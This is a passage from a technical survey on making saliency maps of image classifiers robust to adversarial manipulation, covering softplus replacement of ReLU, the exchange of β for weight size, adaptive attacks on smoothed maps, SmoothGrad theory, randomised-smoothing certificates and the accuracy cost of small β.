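where f is the training loss and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If this curvature is nowhere more than δ, then for an image change of length r the relative change in the gradient is at most rδ · e^(rδ). The exponential factor allows for the gradient itself growing along the way. When rδ is small, the limit is roughly r times the curvature.

Average Hessian norm and normalised curvature can rank networks differently for smoothness. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, a network trained to have small gradients had a smaller average Hessian norm than their low-curvature network (777 against 1,144) but a larger normalised curvature (89 against 70). Normalised curvature is the relevant measure for maps that the software rescales before showing them. The 2019 theorem also accounts for scale by dividing by c, but it uses the shortest gradient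 anywhere in the neighbourhood.

The theorem also does not fully cover the networks in the experiments. The layer formula assumes fully connected layers and an activation function that can be differentiated twice. Convolutions meet the first assumption because they are linear and can be written as large matrices with repeated entries. Max-pooling does not fit the formula because it passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. When a different value becomes the largest, the derivative switches abruptly to the path through that value, whatever the β. The convolutional network that Dombrowski and colleagues trained has two max-pooling layers, so replacing its ReLUs with softplus smooths the activation functions but does not remove the abrupt changes caused by pooling.

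Others have developed more precise ways to bound the curvature of a particular network. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives an upper bound that can be computed efficiently for networks with differentiable activations. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes its bounds layer by layer and tests the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Both methods were meant to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, but a proven limit on the second derivatives of a class output would also limit the change in its gradient map.

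*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) counts the methods of the later paper by Dombrowski and colleagues among the empirical defences that lack theoretical guarantees. For a user, this description is reasonable, even though the later paper contains two theorems. A guarantee would state how far an attacker can move a particular map with an image change of a particular size. The theorems show which quantities matter, but the values that the layer formula gives for deep networks are far too large to provide such a guarantee.

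### Exchanging β for weight size

The value of β also has no meaning apart from the weights. In an appendix, Dombrowski and colleagues note that a softplus with one parameter is a rescaled softplus with another:

softplus_β₁(x) = (β₂/β₁) · softplus_β₂((β₁/β₂) · x).

This makes it possible to change β without changing the network's behaviour. To go from β₁ = 10 to β₂ = 1, one multiplies the first layer's weights by 10, divides the last layer's weights by 10, and multiplies the biases of every layer except the last by 10. The new network gives the same output for every input, so it has the same gradient maps and is just as easy to manipulate, despite its smaller β.

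If the last layer has no activation function, as is usual when g is a class score, the Hessian bound loses its last term. The bound then stays the same when the first layer's norm is multiplied by 10 and the last layer's norm and β are each divided by 10, because the first layer's norm is squared in every remaining term. The claim that a smaller β gives more stable maps therefore depends on the weight norms not growing to compensate, a condition the paper states explicitly.

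A network could in principle undo the smoothing during training by learning larger weights to offset a lower β. Dombrowski and colleagues report that this does not happen. When they trained networks from scratch with different values of β, the weight norms remained similar. Without weight decay, which would have discouraged large weights, the overall weight norm was 30.0 at β = 10 and 28.8 at β = 0.5. They also converted trained networks from β = 1 to 10 and from 10 to 1. The norms varied much more from layer to layer in the converted networks than in any of the trained ones, and the average norm was higher than before the conversion.

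This is good evidence that the training runs did not reach the rescaled solution. But it comes from one small architecture trained on CIFAR-10 with one procedure, and mathematically, a different procedure could still enlarge the weights.

Post-hoc replacement avoids this problem because the copy keeps the original's weights, so nothing can compensate for the smaller β. But the identity still matters when choosing β. How much β = 1 smooths depends on the size of the weighted sums inside the network, which can differ between two ReLU networks that compute the same function. Multiplying the first layer's weights and the hidden biases by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves a ReLU network's outputs and maps unchanged, but softplus with β = 1 then has the effect that β = 10 had before. A value that worked well on one network is therefore only a starting point for the next. Differences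 of scale may also be why the attack on DenseNet-121 needed larger values of β.

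## Replacing ReLU only when the map is computed

The limit on how far a map can change is proportional to β, so a user can lower it by choosing a small β. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed post-hoc replacement in 2019 for this reason. The ReLU network makes the prediction, and a softplus copy with the same weights and a small β supplies the map.

### The procedure

The user runs the same image through both networks. The gradient map is the derivative of the copy's score for the class that the original predicted. That class has to come from the original because the copy may rank the classes differently. For other types of map, the user applies the usual rules to the copy. LRP, for example, uses the copy's activations.

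Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass through the copy. SmoothGrad, which has a similar effect, averages gradient maps over noisy versions of the image, typically 10 to 50, and needs a forward and a backward pass for each. Because post-hoc replacement requires no retraining, it can also be used by someone who has a network's weights but not its training data, such as a hospital that bought the model.

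The only setting is β. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a value around one works well, and used 0.8 when they attacked smoothed maps. They gave no rule for adjusting β for other networks.

The replacement needs little code. *Writing Custom Canonizers*, in the documentation of the saliency-map library Zennit, has an example that swaps a model's ReLU modules for softplus and later restores them. The default is β = 10 because the developers wrote the example for computing second derivatives, as an attacker does. Using it as a defence requires a lower β. The developers also warn that if a change alters the model's output, the resulting map explains the altered function instead of the original.

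Zennit also includes a variant called BetaSmooth, which leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces ReLU's slope with the sigmoid in the backward pass, so the output is still the original network's. With a single hidden layer, both variants give the same gradient map. In deeper networks they differ, because each softplus layer in the copy outputs more than ReLU would, which changes the input to the next layer. The BetaSmooth map of a deep network is generally not the derivative of any function, so the geometric argument about surfaces of constant output does not directly apply to it.

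Dombrowski and colleagues preferred smoothing to an earlier idea of limiting how much the map may change for any small change in the image. They objected that such a map would stay the same even when a small change drastically alters the output, which is when the user needs to see a different map. They said they wanted to limit only the curvature of the surface of constant output. But their proof begins by bounding the whole input Hessian of the softplus copy, which includes the directions in which the output changes. A smaller β restrains the map in those directions too, so their objection applies to some extent to their own method.

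### Testing the defence on an attacker who ignores it

One of the two original tests reuses images that an attacker manipulated to change the ordinary ReLU map. Dombrowski and colleagues computed each image's map with smaller and smaller values of β. As β fell, the map lost its resemblance to the attacker's target and came to resemble the map of the unmanipulated image. They chart this for the gradient map and LRP, with example maps at β = 5 and β = 0.8, and report that the method works for all six map types.

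The chart in the preprint covers β from 1 to 100. The corresponding chart in the conference version runs from 100 to 10,000, which does not fit the examples printed beside it. The preprint's scale is probably right, and a reader who took β from the conference chart would get almost no smoothing.

The two-pixel classifier, S = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, shows why the manipulation disappears. Raising x₂ from 0.50 to 0.52 changes its ReLU map from (2, −1) to (0, 1), but the map from a softplus copy with β = 10 only moves from (1.05, −0.05) to (0.95, 0.05). The attacker's search did not optimise for a change in the smoothed map. It pushed the image just past the kink at x₁ = x₂, which is enough to close the ReLU gate but changes the softplus gate only slightly.

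An attacker who knows about the copy would aim at the copy's map instead. To turn the β = 10 map into (0.1, 0.9) while keeping the original score at 0.52, the attacker has to lower x₁ from 0.51 to about 0.23 and raise x₂ to 0.52. One pixel now changes by 0.28, where a change of 0.02 was enough before. At β = 1 the attacker cannot get near the target if pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, because even with x₁ at 0 the map is still (0.75, 0.25).

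In this example smoothing makes manipulation harder, but only the second calculation shows it. A defence would pass the test with reused images even if an informed attacker could defeat it with an equally small change. The test shows that smoothing defeats an attacker who does not know about it. That has some practical value, but the method is public and attackers routinely replace ReLU in their own search.

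It is also unclear how fully the test restores the original map. In the example, the copy gives (0.95, 0.05), which is close to the smoothed map of the original image but far from its ReLU map, (2, −1). Dombrowski and colleagues do not state which of these two maps their chart uses as the reference. The two may differ greatly, because another chart in their supplement shows an image's smoothed gradient map moving away from its ReLU map as β falls, on a PCC scale that reaches down to 0.2. A high correlation with the smoothed original would show that the manipulation is gone, but not that the user has recovered the ReLU map.

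### Attacking the smoothed map directly

A conference reviewer of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues asked whether the smoothed maps were tested on the old manipulated images or on new ones made to attack the smoothed maps. The paper reports both tests. The direct attack, which uses new images, is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

In this test the attacker minimises the same loss as before, with the same weights on its two terms, but h is now the map that the copy produces. β stays at 0.8 throughout. The attacker has the advantage of optimising the same map that the user will see, whereas an attacker of ordinary maps has to search on a softplus approximation, and the result may not transfer to the ReLU network.

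Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks and published the results as charts, without a table of values. For all six map types, attacks on the smoothed version produced maps less like the target than attacks on the ordinary version did, with a higher MSE and a lower SSIM and PCC. The chart scales give a rough idea of the size of the difference. For undefended maps, the PCC with the target was roughly between 0.7 and 1. In the charts that include smoothed maps, the PCC scale extends down to about 0.25, and the top of the MSE scale rises from under 10⁻⁹ to about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

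The supplement also compares the attacks image by image for the gradient map and LRP. For most images, the match to the target was worse when the attacker aimed at the smoothed map.

These less successful attacks changed the images about as much as before, or slightly more, so they were no harder to notice. The changes were still small, with an image MSE of at most about 0.001 in these charts for pixel values between 0 and 1. This corresponds to a typical change of 0.03 per value, or about 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

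### How strong the direct attack was

A defence can look strong because the attacker stopped too early. For every attack, the supplement lists the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. For five of the six map types, both are smaller in the attacks on smoothed maps than in those on unsmoothed maps.

| Map type | Steps, ordinary map | Learning rate, ordinary map | Steps, smoothed map | Learning rate, smoothed map | Steps × rate, ordinary divided by smoothed |
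|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1,500 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.00025 | 12 |
| Gradient × input | 1,500 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.00025 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 500 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.0025 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1,500 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.0005 | 6 |
| Pattern attribution | 1,500 | 0.002 | 500 | 0.0005 | 12 |
| LRP | 1,500 | 0.0002 | 1,500 | 0.0002 | 1 |

The last column is a rough measure of search effort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the rule of thumb that the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the step size. By that rule, cutting the learning rate for the gradient map to a quarter calls for 6,000 steps instead of 1,500, but the attack took 500. The attack on SmoothGrad maps used 1,500 steps and three times the ordinary learning rate for the gradient map. Dombrowski and colleagues give no reason for these choices.

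The numbers alone are not enough to show that the attack was too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially between defences. A smoothed map may well need fewer steps, because at β = 0.8 nearly every gate has a slope the attacker can use. How far each step goes also depends on the steepness of the loss as well as the learning rate.

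The attacks on smoothed maps altered the images at least as much as the attacks on ordinary maps did, despite the smaller step count and learning rate. This is better evidence that the search was active. The loss has no term to keep the image change small, so these two settings also determine how visible the change is. The experimenters may have chosen smaller values to keep the changes comparable. If so, the test shows that the attacker gets a worse match for a similar amount of visible change, which is a useful result. It would not show how much the match improves if the attacker accepts more visible changes.

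There is no evidence that the search had finished. The guide from 2019 recommends plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to check that nothing improves. The supplement has such a plot for the ordinary gradient map, covering about 2,000 steps, but none for a smoothed map. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the attack on the smoothed gradient map had levelled off at step 500 or was still improving.

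The comparison is better controlled for LRP, because both attacks used the same number of steps, learning rate and loss weights. The smoothed LRP maps were still harder to manipulate, so a shorter search cannot explain the whole benefit of smoothing. However, the two searches may not have been equally effective, since settings that suit one map may not suit the other.

An attacker could also have tried more than one kind of search. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* advises using attacks with substantially different strategies, because close variants of one method tend to give similar results. All the direct attacks here follow the slope of the same loss at one fixed β. An attacker might, for instance, start with a smaller β and raise it to 0.8 during the search, as the attack on ordinary maps raises β from 10 to 100.

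Two details of the set-up also affect what the results mean:

- The user takes the prediction from the original network, so a realistic attacker has to hold the original's output constant. Dombrowski and colleagues do not specify whether the output term in the loss refers to the original or to the copy, and for the attacks on smoothed maps they report only the similarity of maps and images. An attacker who constrains the wrong network may end up with an image that the original classifies differently.
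- They also leave open whether the target was the smoothed or the ordinary map of the target image. A smoothed network may be unable to produce the grainy pattern of an ordinary map from any image at all. Measuring the attack against such a target would make smoothing look more effective than it is.

### Missing the target does not mean the map is correct

The direct attack counts as successful if the manipulated map resembles the map the attacker chose. Low similarity to that target helps the user only if the manipulated map still resembles the original, and the charts of the direct attack do not compare those two maps.

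An attack can miss its target map and still change the original, as an example with four pixels shows. Suppose the original map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the attacker wants (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), but the search ends at (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The PCC with the target is −0.33, so by this measure the attack has failed completely. But the PCC with the original is also −0.33. A doctor who relied on this map would look in the wrong place, though not where the attacker intended.

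Matching a whole target map is also much harder than the goals of the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, such as moving relevance away from the most relevant pixels. Such an attack on the smoothed map would test the defence more rigorously, because the attacker has far more ways to succeed. For deep networks, the curvature bound is too loose to replace this test. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) later reported that combining several types of attack can still manipulate smoothed maps.

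### Why LRP also benefits

The 2019 theorem does not cover LRP, which does not use the output's derivatives. In the version that Dombrowski and colleagues used, unit i in a hidden layer receives the relevance

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ wᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖ wₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ,

where xᵢ is the unit's output, wᵢⱼ⁺ is its weight to unit j in the next layer if that weight is positive and zero otherwise, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. The activation function enters through the outputs xᵢ, and only their proportions matter.

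Proportions can change abruptly with ReLU because its output can be exactly zero. Take a unit j that receives input from two units, A and B, each with weight 1. If the weighted sums inside A and B are 0.02 and −0.02, ReLU gives outputs of 0.02 and 0, and A receives all of j's relevance. If the two sums are swapped, B receives all of it. With softplus and β = 0.8, the outputs are 0.876 and 0.856, so A's share is 50.6% before the swap and 49.4% after it.

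A short calculation links this effect to β. When the weighted sum inside a softplus unit changes by a small amount t, the unit's output changes by at most a fraction βt of its value. ReLU has no such limit, because an output close to zero can double or vanish after a tiny change. The shares of relevance that LRP assigns in a hidden layer are ratios of these outputs, so they also change more slowly when β is small. This makes the observed benefit plausible, but the calculation covers only one step of the rule. A full proof would have to follow the relevance through all the layers, including the first, where LRP uses a different formula for the pixels.

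Guided backpropagation and pattern attribution are closer to the gradient map, because both pass a signal backwards through the same gates. Softplus makes those gates open and close gradually, whatever else the method does to the signal. A similar bound therefore seems possible for both methods, but the paper does not derive one.

For LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution, the evidence for the benefit is experimental. LRP has the fairest experimental comparison of the six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that their experiments strongly suggest similar theoretical results for such methods, and left the proof to future work. They also noticed that the gradient map begins to look like the maps of these three methods as β falls. For the gradient map, there is a proof that the limit on its change falls with β, but the size of the measured benefit is less certain because the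 search was shorter.

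## Smooth activations and averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, stabilises a map without replacing the network's ReLUs. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a network with a single unit, this average equals the gradient map of a softplus network, with β corresponding to an amount of noise. The equality fails in deeper networks, where noise averaging offers guarantees for individual images that softplus lacks.

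### A single unit

Let the network be g(x) = relu(w · x), where w is the unit's list of weights and z = w · x is its weighted sum. The gradient map is w if z is positive and zero otherwise. Now add noise that lowers z by a random amount u. The gate is open whenever u is less than z, so the average gradient map is

w · P(u < z),

where P(u < z) is the probability that the gate is open. ReLU's abrupt step from 0 to 1 thus becomes a gradual rise whose shape depends on the noise. For the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution,

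P(u < z) = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)).

This is the sigmoid, which is the derivative of softplus, so the average is exactly the gradient map of softplus(w · x). The bell curve is the second derivative of softplus. The equality holds for the exact average, which SmoothGrad would need infinitely many samples to reach.

The standard deviation of this noise, in units of the weighted sum, is π/(√3 β), or about 1.8/β. SmoothGrad usually uses normally distributed noise, but this makes little difference, because with the same standard deviation the probability of an open gate differs from the sigmoid by at most 0.023. Dombrowski and colleagues give a slightly smaller width for the matching normal distribution, about 1.74/β. They call it a variance, but it only makes sense as a standard deviation.

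The two-pixel classifier, S = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, has only one gate, so the result applies to it. At x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.50, noise that corresponds to β = 10 leaves the gate open in 52.5% of the copies. Those copies have the map (2, −1) and the others have (0, 1). Their average is (1.05, −0.05), the softplus map from the first section. With 50 copies, however, the first entry would typically be off by about 0.14, and a second run on the same image would give a slightly different map.

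In practice, users add noise to the pixels, not to the weighted sum. The same pixel noise disturbs the sum more when the weights are larger, so in the theorem logistic input noise with parameter β corresponds to softplus with parameter β/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Pixel noise with β = 10 therefore acts like softplus with β = 2 on a unit whose weight vector has length 5, but like softplus with β = 20 on one of length 0.5. Even in a network with one hidden layer, using the same softplus β for all units generally does not match any single level of pixel noise.

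The published proof has a small gap. It draws independent logistic noise for each pixel and then treats the combined noise along w as logistic too. That is correct if the unit depends on only one pixel, but a weighted sum of many independent logistic values is approximately normally distributed. The standard deviation is still right, so the theorem remains a good approximation.

### Why the equality fails in deeper networks

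SmoothGrad adds noise only to the input and runs each noisy copy through the original network, so the ReLU units are active only in combinations that the network can produce. Softplus instead gives every unit at every layer a derivative between 0 and 1, and backpropagation multiplies these derivatives across layers.

A network with two ReLUs in sequence shows the difference:

f(a) = relu(−relu(a)).

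The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the outer one never receives a positive number, and f is zero for every a. The gradient is therefore zero at every noisy copy of the input, and so is the average. In the softplus version, at a = 0, the inner softplus has a derivative of 1/2 and the outer one has a derivative of 1/3. With the sign change between them, the slope is −1/6. This slope is the same for every β, but a larger β confines the effect to a narrower region around zero. The softplus map shows a dependence on a that neither the original network nor any noisy copy has.

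The two methods also differ in how much they smooth each unit. Input noise grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers, depending on the weights, while softplus smooths every unit over the same width, however strongly the image affects that unit. Averaging over noisy inputs also smooths the abrupt switches in max-pooling layers, but replacing ReLU with softplus leaves them in place.

Despite these differences, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods produce visually similar maps on deep networks, both much less grainy than the ordinary gradient map. For images manipulated against ordinary maps, averaging the maps over ten noisy copies and increasing the noise also made the manipulation disappear, both for the gradient map and for LRP.

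In direct attacks on gradient and LRP maps, SmoothGrad and post-hoc softplus replacement resisted about equally well. However, the attacks on SmoothGrad searched for longer. The number of steps times the learning rate was 36 times as large as in the attack on softplus for gradient maps, and 1.5 times as large for LRP. Without evidence that both searches had finished, the results do not establish which defence is stronger. SmoothGrad does require more computation, taking 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network as softplus.

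### The blurred network

Wang and colleagues extended the theory of SmoothGrad to networks of any depth. They showed that averaging gradient maps over normally distributed noise gives the gradient map of a blurred network, whose output for each image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. SmoothGrad therefore explains a substitute for the original network, as post-hoc replacement does, but the substitute's output is an average of the original network's own outputs.

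For SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ, they prove that their Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in the map to λ times the change in the image, holds everywhere with

λ ≤ 2F/σ²,

where F is the largest absolute value the output can take. If the output is a softmax probability, F is 1, and noise of σ = 0.2 gives λ ≤ 50. Unlike the β bound, this limit does not depend on the weights or the number of layers.

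The bound is still too loose to protect a particular map. At σ = 0.2, the averaged gradient of a probability has a length of at most about 2, so two such maps can differ by at most about 4. The bound adds information only for image changes shorter than 0.08. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 image, alters each value by about a twentieth of a brightness step on a scale of 0 to 255.

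Wang and colleagues also claim that the ordinary gradient map is robust, with a λ proportional to L, if the output changes by at most L times the change in the image. But their proof divides by the distance to the neighbouring image whose map differs most, and that distance can be arbitrarily small. The two-pixel classifier is a counterexample. Its output never changes by more than about 2.2 times the change in the image, yet its map jumps by 2.8 over an arbitrarily short step, so no finite λ works.

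They use this claim to derive a minimum noise level, σ > √(δF/L), above which SmoothGrad's limit within a radius δ is lower than the gradient map's. The gradient map's limit is not a fixed number, so the rule is a poor guide to choosing σ.

### Testing normal and uniform noise

Wang and colleagues also proposed *Uniform Gradient*, which replaces the normally distributed noise with noise distributed evenly within a fixed radius. The idea comes from computer graphics, where Laplacian smoothing evens out a surface by averaging neighbouring points.

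They attacked four map types on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and a flower dataset, and on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used a ResNet-20 for the smaller images and a pre-trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ran each attack at four limits, letting each pixel value change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. The table gives the average cosine distance between the original and attacked maps for the top-k attack, where 0 means the same pattern. The values are the published areas under the curve divided by 3, the width of the range of limits on the logarithmic scale.

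| Map type | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | Flowers (64 × 64) | ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

On ImageNet, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient both roughly halved the cosine distance. The average share of the 1,000 most relevant pixels that stayed in the top 1,000 rose from 24% for the gradient map to 46% for SmoothGrad and 51% for Uniform Gradient. On CIFAR-10, averaging hardly changed the cosine distance, but the share of the 20 most relevant pixels that stayed in the top 20 rose from 17% for the gradient map to 25% for SmoothGrad and 98% for Uniform Gradient.

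Wang and colleagues suggest that normal noise suits small images and uniform noise large ones. Different noise levels could be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. On the two smaller datasets, Uniform Gradient used a radius of 4 brightness steps, while SmoothGrad used a standard deviation of a tenth of the image's brightness range, or about 25 steps for an image with full contrast. Uniform Gradient may have had larger cosine distances than SmoothGrad on these datasets because it hardly smoothed, although this would not explain the 98% on CIFAR-10.

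The attacks were also fairly weak, with 50 steps each, compared with up to 300 in the original top-k attack. In a separate experiment on 200 ImageNet images, a mass-centre attack aimed only at the ordinary gradient map changed SmoothGrad maps by 0.16 on average and Uniform Gradient maps by 0.14, the same amounts as the attacks aimed directly at those maps. An attack that targets a map should change it more than one that ignores it, so the direct attacks probably did not find the worst manipulations, although the comparison is rough because the attacks and image sets differ.

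The experiments also tested slightly different maps from the ones the theory describes, because the software multiplied the gradient map and both averaged maps by the image. The bound of 2F/σ² does not cover this multiplication.

### Guaranteeing a minimum similarity

Noise averaging can limit how much a saliency map changes, and this limit can be derived without analysing the network's internals. When an attacker shifts the image, the noisy copies around it shift by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new sets of copies largely overlap, so the two averages are taken over mostly the same inputs. *Randomised smoothing* uses this overlap to give a guarantee, called a certificate, for a particular image. To give such a guarantee, the β bound would need a constant built from all the weight matrices, which is never computed in the experiments on smoothed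 maps.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, certify the cosine similarity between the averaged map of an image and that of any version of it within distance ε. They draw the noise evenly from a ball of radius r around the image. The two averages can differ only through noisy copies that lie in one ball but not the other. If no single map is longer than M, the averaged map changes by at most

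A = M · V_U / V_S,

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the total volume of the parts that do not overlap. From this they derive a guaranteed cosine similarity of

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + A²),

where h is the averaged map of the original image. For integrated gradients on ImageNet, with r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, they report a guarantee of 0.30. They use 100,000 noisy copies by default and report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. That would mean more than 6,000 copies a second, so the ImageNet runs may have used fewer.

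The formula for T is too optimistic. It assumes that the worst change is at right angles to the original map, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. Suppose the original map is (1, 0) and the change has length 0.5. A change at right angles gives (1, 0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.89, while a change to (0.75, 0.43) gives 0.87. The correct minimum is

√(1 − (A/‖h‖)²),

provided that A is smaller than ‖h‖. If A is larger, the new map can point in any direction, including the opposite one.

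A value of T below 0.71 means that A is larger than ‖h‖. The guaranteed similarities in Wang and Kong's tables for MNIST and ImageNet range from 0.17 to 0.64, so they guarantee nothing for a typical image. In a check on MNIST, none of the 200,000 attacked images per setting violated the bound, but this shows only that the attacks did not reach the worst case.

The corrected formula requires very strong noise. Since ‖h‖ cannot exceed M, guaranteeing a cosine similarity of 0.9 against image changes of length 0.5 takes noise with a typical size of at least 0.9 per colour value, which would drown out the image because the full brightness range is 1.

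The certificate also depends on knowing M. The sum of a map's entries does not limit the map's length, since entries of 100 and −99 add up to only 1. Wang and Kong nevertheless consider integrated gradients well bounded because its entries add up to the change in the output. A safe value of M would have to come from a limit on the network's gradient, and deriving that limit from the weights runs into the same problem as the β bound.

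Averaging helped against actual attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. With r = 0.5, the rank correlation between original and attacked maps rose from 0.17 to 0.38 for integrated gradients, but only from 0.15 to 0.17 for the gradient map. For networks already trained to have stable maps, averaging made little difference or slightly lowered the correlation.

### Certifying individual pixels

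A similarity score for the whole map does not tell a doctor which highlighted pixels to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies each pixel separately, and works as follows:

1. Add normal noise to the image 100 times and compute a map for each copy.
2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it receives the same label with a probability above a threshold τ. Otherwise, leave it uncertified.

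The certificate holds for any image change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. A shift of length R can at worst lower the probability of the label from τ to one half, so a smaller shift cannot change the majority label. The main experiments use σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives R = 0.10, with a confidence of 99.9%.

The method needs no constant such as M, because each label has only two possible values. It works with any type of map and any network, but the guarantee covers the majority labels, not the map that the user would otherwise see. It also requires computing 100 maps per image, and the experimenters tested only 100 images because of the computation involved.

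The certified radius is small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to changes of length 0.10 could alter about 650 of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet photograph by one brightness step each. The direct attacks on smoothed maps by Dombrowski and colleagues used image changes of length up to about 12.

Of the 12 map types tested, LRP and RISE had the most certified pixels at the input layer. RISE covers random parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The gradient map, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost none, because noise keeps changing which pixels rank highest. SmoothGrad maps may be more stable than this result suggests, because SmoothGrad averages the values before ranking the pixels, which cancels much of the random variation, whereas this certificate requires the individual noisy maps to agree.

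Certified pixels are not always informative. When computed at the network's final layer instead of at the input, the gradient map and guided backpropagation had among the most certified pixels. But in a test with four photographs arranged in a grid, those pixels fell in the photograph of the class in question about as often as they would by chance.

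## What a small β costs in accuracy and faithfulness

Post-hoc replacement does not affect the accuracy of the user's predictions, because the original ReLU network still makes them. With a small β, however, the softplus copy that supplies the map may classify images badly, and its map may no longer describe the network that made the prediction.

Accuracy and faithfulness can be lost separately. Suppose the replacement added 100 to the copy's score for "church" on every image and changed nothing else. The copy would label every image a church, but its gradient maps would match the original's exactly because the derivatives of its scores would stay the same. The two-pixel classifier, S = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, can keep its label while its map changes. Suppose it labels an image a dog whenever S is above 0.3. At x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.50, the original scores 0.52 and a copy with β = 10 scores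 0.65, so both give the label "dog", but their gradient maps are (2, −1) and (1.05, −0.05), respectively.

### How the replacement disturbs a trained network

Softplus is larger than ReLU at every point, so each unit in the copy passes larger values to the next layer than that layer was trained on. If a unit's weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution across images, its average output is 0.40 with ReLU and 0.81 with softplus at β = 1, but only 0.405 with softplus at β = 10.

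Suppose a unit in the next layer receives 100 such inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. With ReLU, if the inputs vary independently, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.58 across images. If 55 of the weights are positive and 45 negative, a typical imbalance for random signs, the weights add up to 1, so the extra 0.41 per input raises the sum by 0.41 on every image. A sum that was positive for half of the images with ReLU is then positive for about three quarters of them. With 45 positive weights and 55 negative, it is positive for only about a quarter.

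Normalisation layers may not correct this shift. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, subtracts a stored mean from each unit's sum and divides by a stored standard deviation. Both values come from training with ReLU, so the shift remains.

In residual networks such as ResNet-50, softplus's excess over ReLU can also build up from block to block. Each block adds a correction to its input and then applies the activation function. When the correction is zero, ReLU leaves a non-negative value unchanged, but softplus raises it. With β = 1, a value of 0 becomes ln 2 = 0.69 after one such block, ln 3 = 1.10 after two and ln 6 = 1.79 after five. With β = 10, it reaches only 0.18 after five.

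These figures are calculations for idealised units. They show how a copy could fail, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Seven ways of training or explaining a network

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured the accuracy of such copies alongside the stability of their maps. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette, a ten-class selection of ImageNet photographs. They compared ordinary training, post-hoc replacement and smooth training with four other methods:

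- a penalty on the size of the input gradient during training;
- adversarial training, which includes images altered to raise the network's error;
- sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after a small change;
- a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable.

They advocate the last method, training with a high learning rate. They theorise that large learning steps prevent training from settling where the loss curves sharply as a function of the weights, and that this also tends to limit how sharply the loss curves as a function of the image. For ResNet-50, they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5.

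They measured how far an attacker could turn the map away from its original direction:

R = max ‖h(x)/‖h(x)‖ − h(x + δ)/‖h(x + δ)‖‖,

where h is the map and δ is a change to the image of length at most 1, after each image has been standardised. A small extra term discourages changes to the output. If the two maps form an angle α, the distance equals 2 sin(α/2), so it is 0 for the same pattern, 1.41 for perpendicular maps and 2 for opposite ones. The attack took 10 steps on each of 500 images.

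The table gives validation accuracy and the average sensitivity R of the gradient map.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Post-hoc replacement | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
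| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

On ResNet-50, both softplus methods used β = 1. Post-hoc replacement gave the most stable maps, but the modified copy classified only 10% of images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. Smooth training reached 75% accuracy and still cut the sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, or from an angle of about 35 degrees to about 6. A ResNet-50 can therefore work with softplus at β = 1, and the copy failed because its weights were trained with a different activation function.

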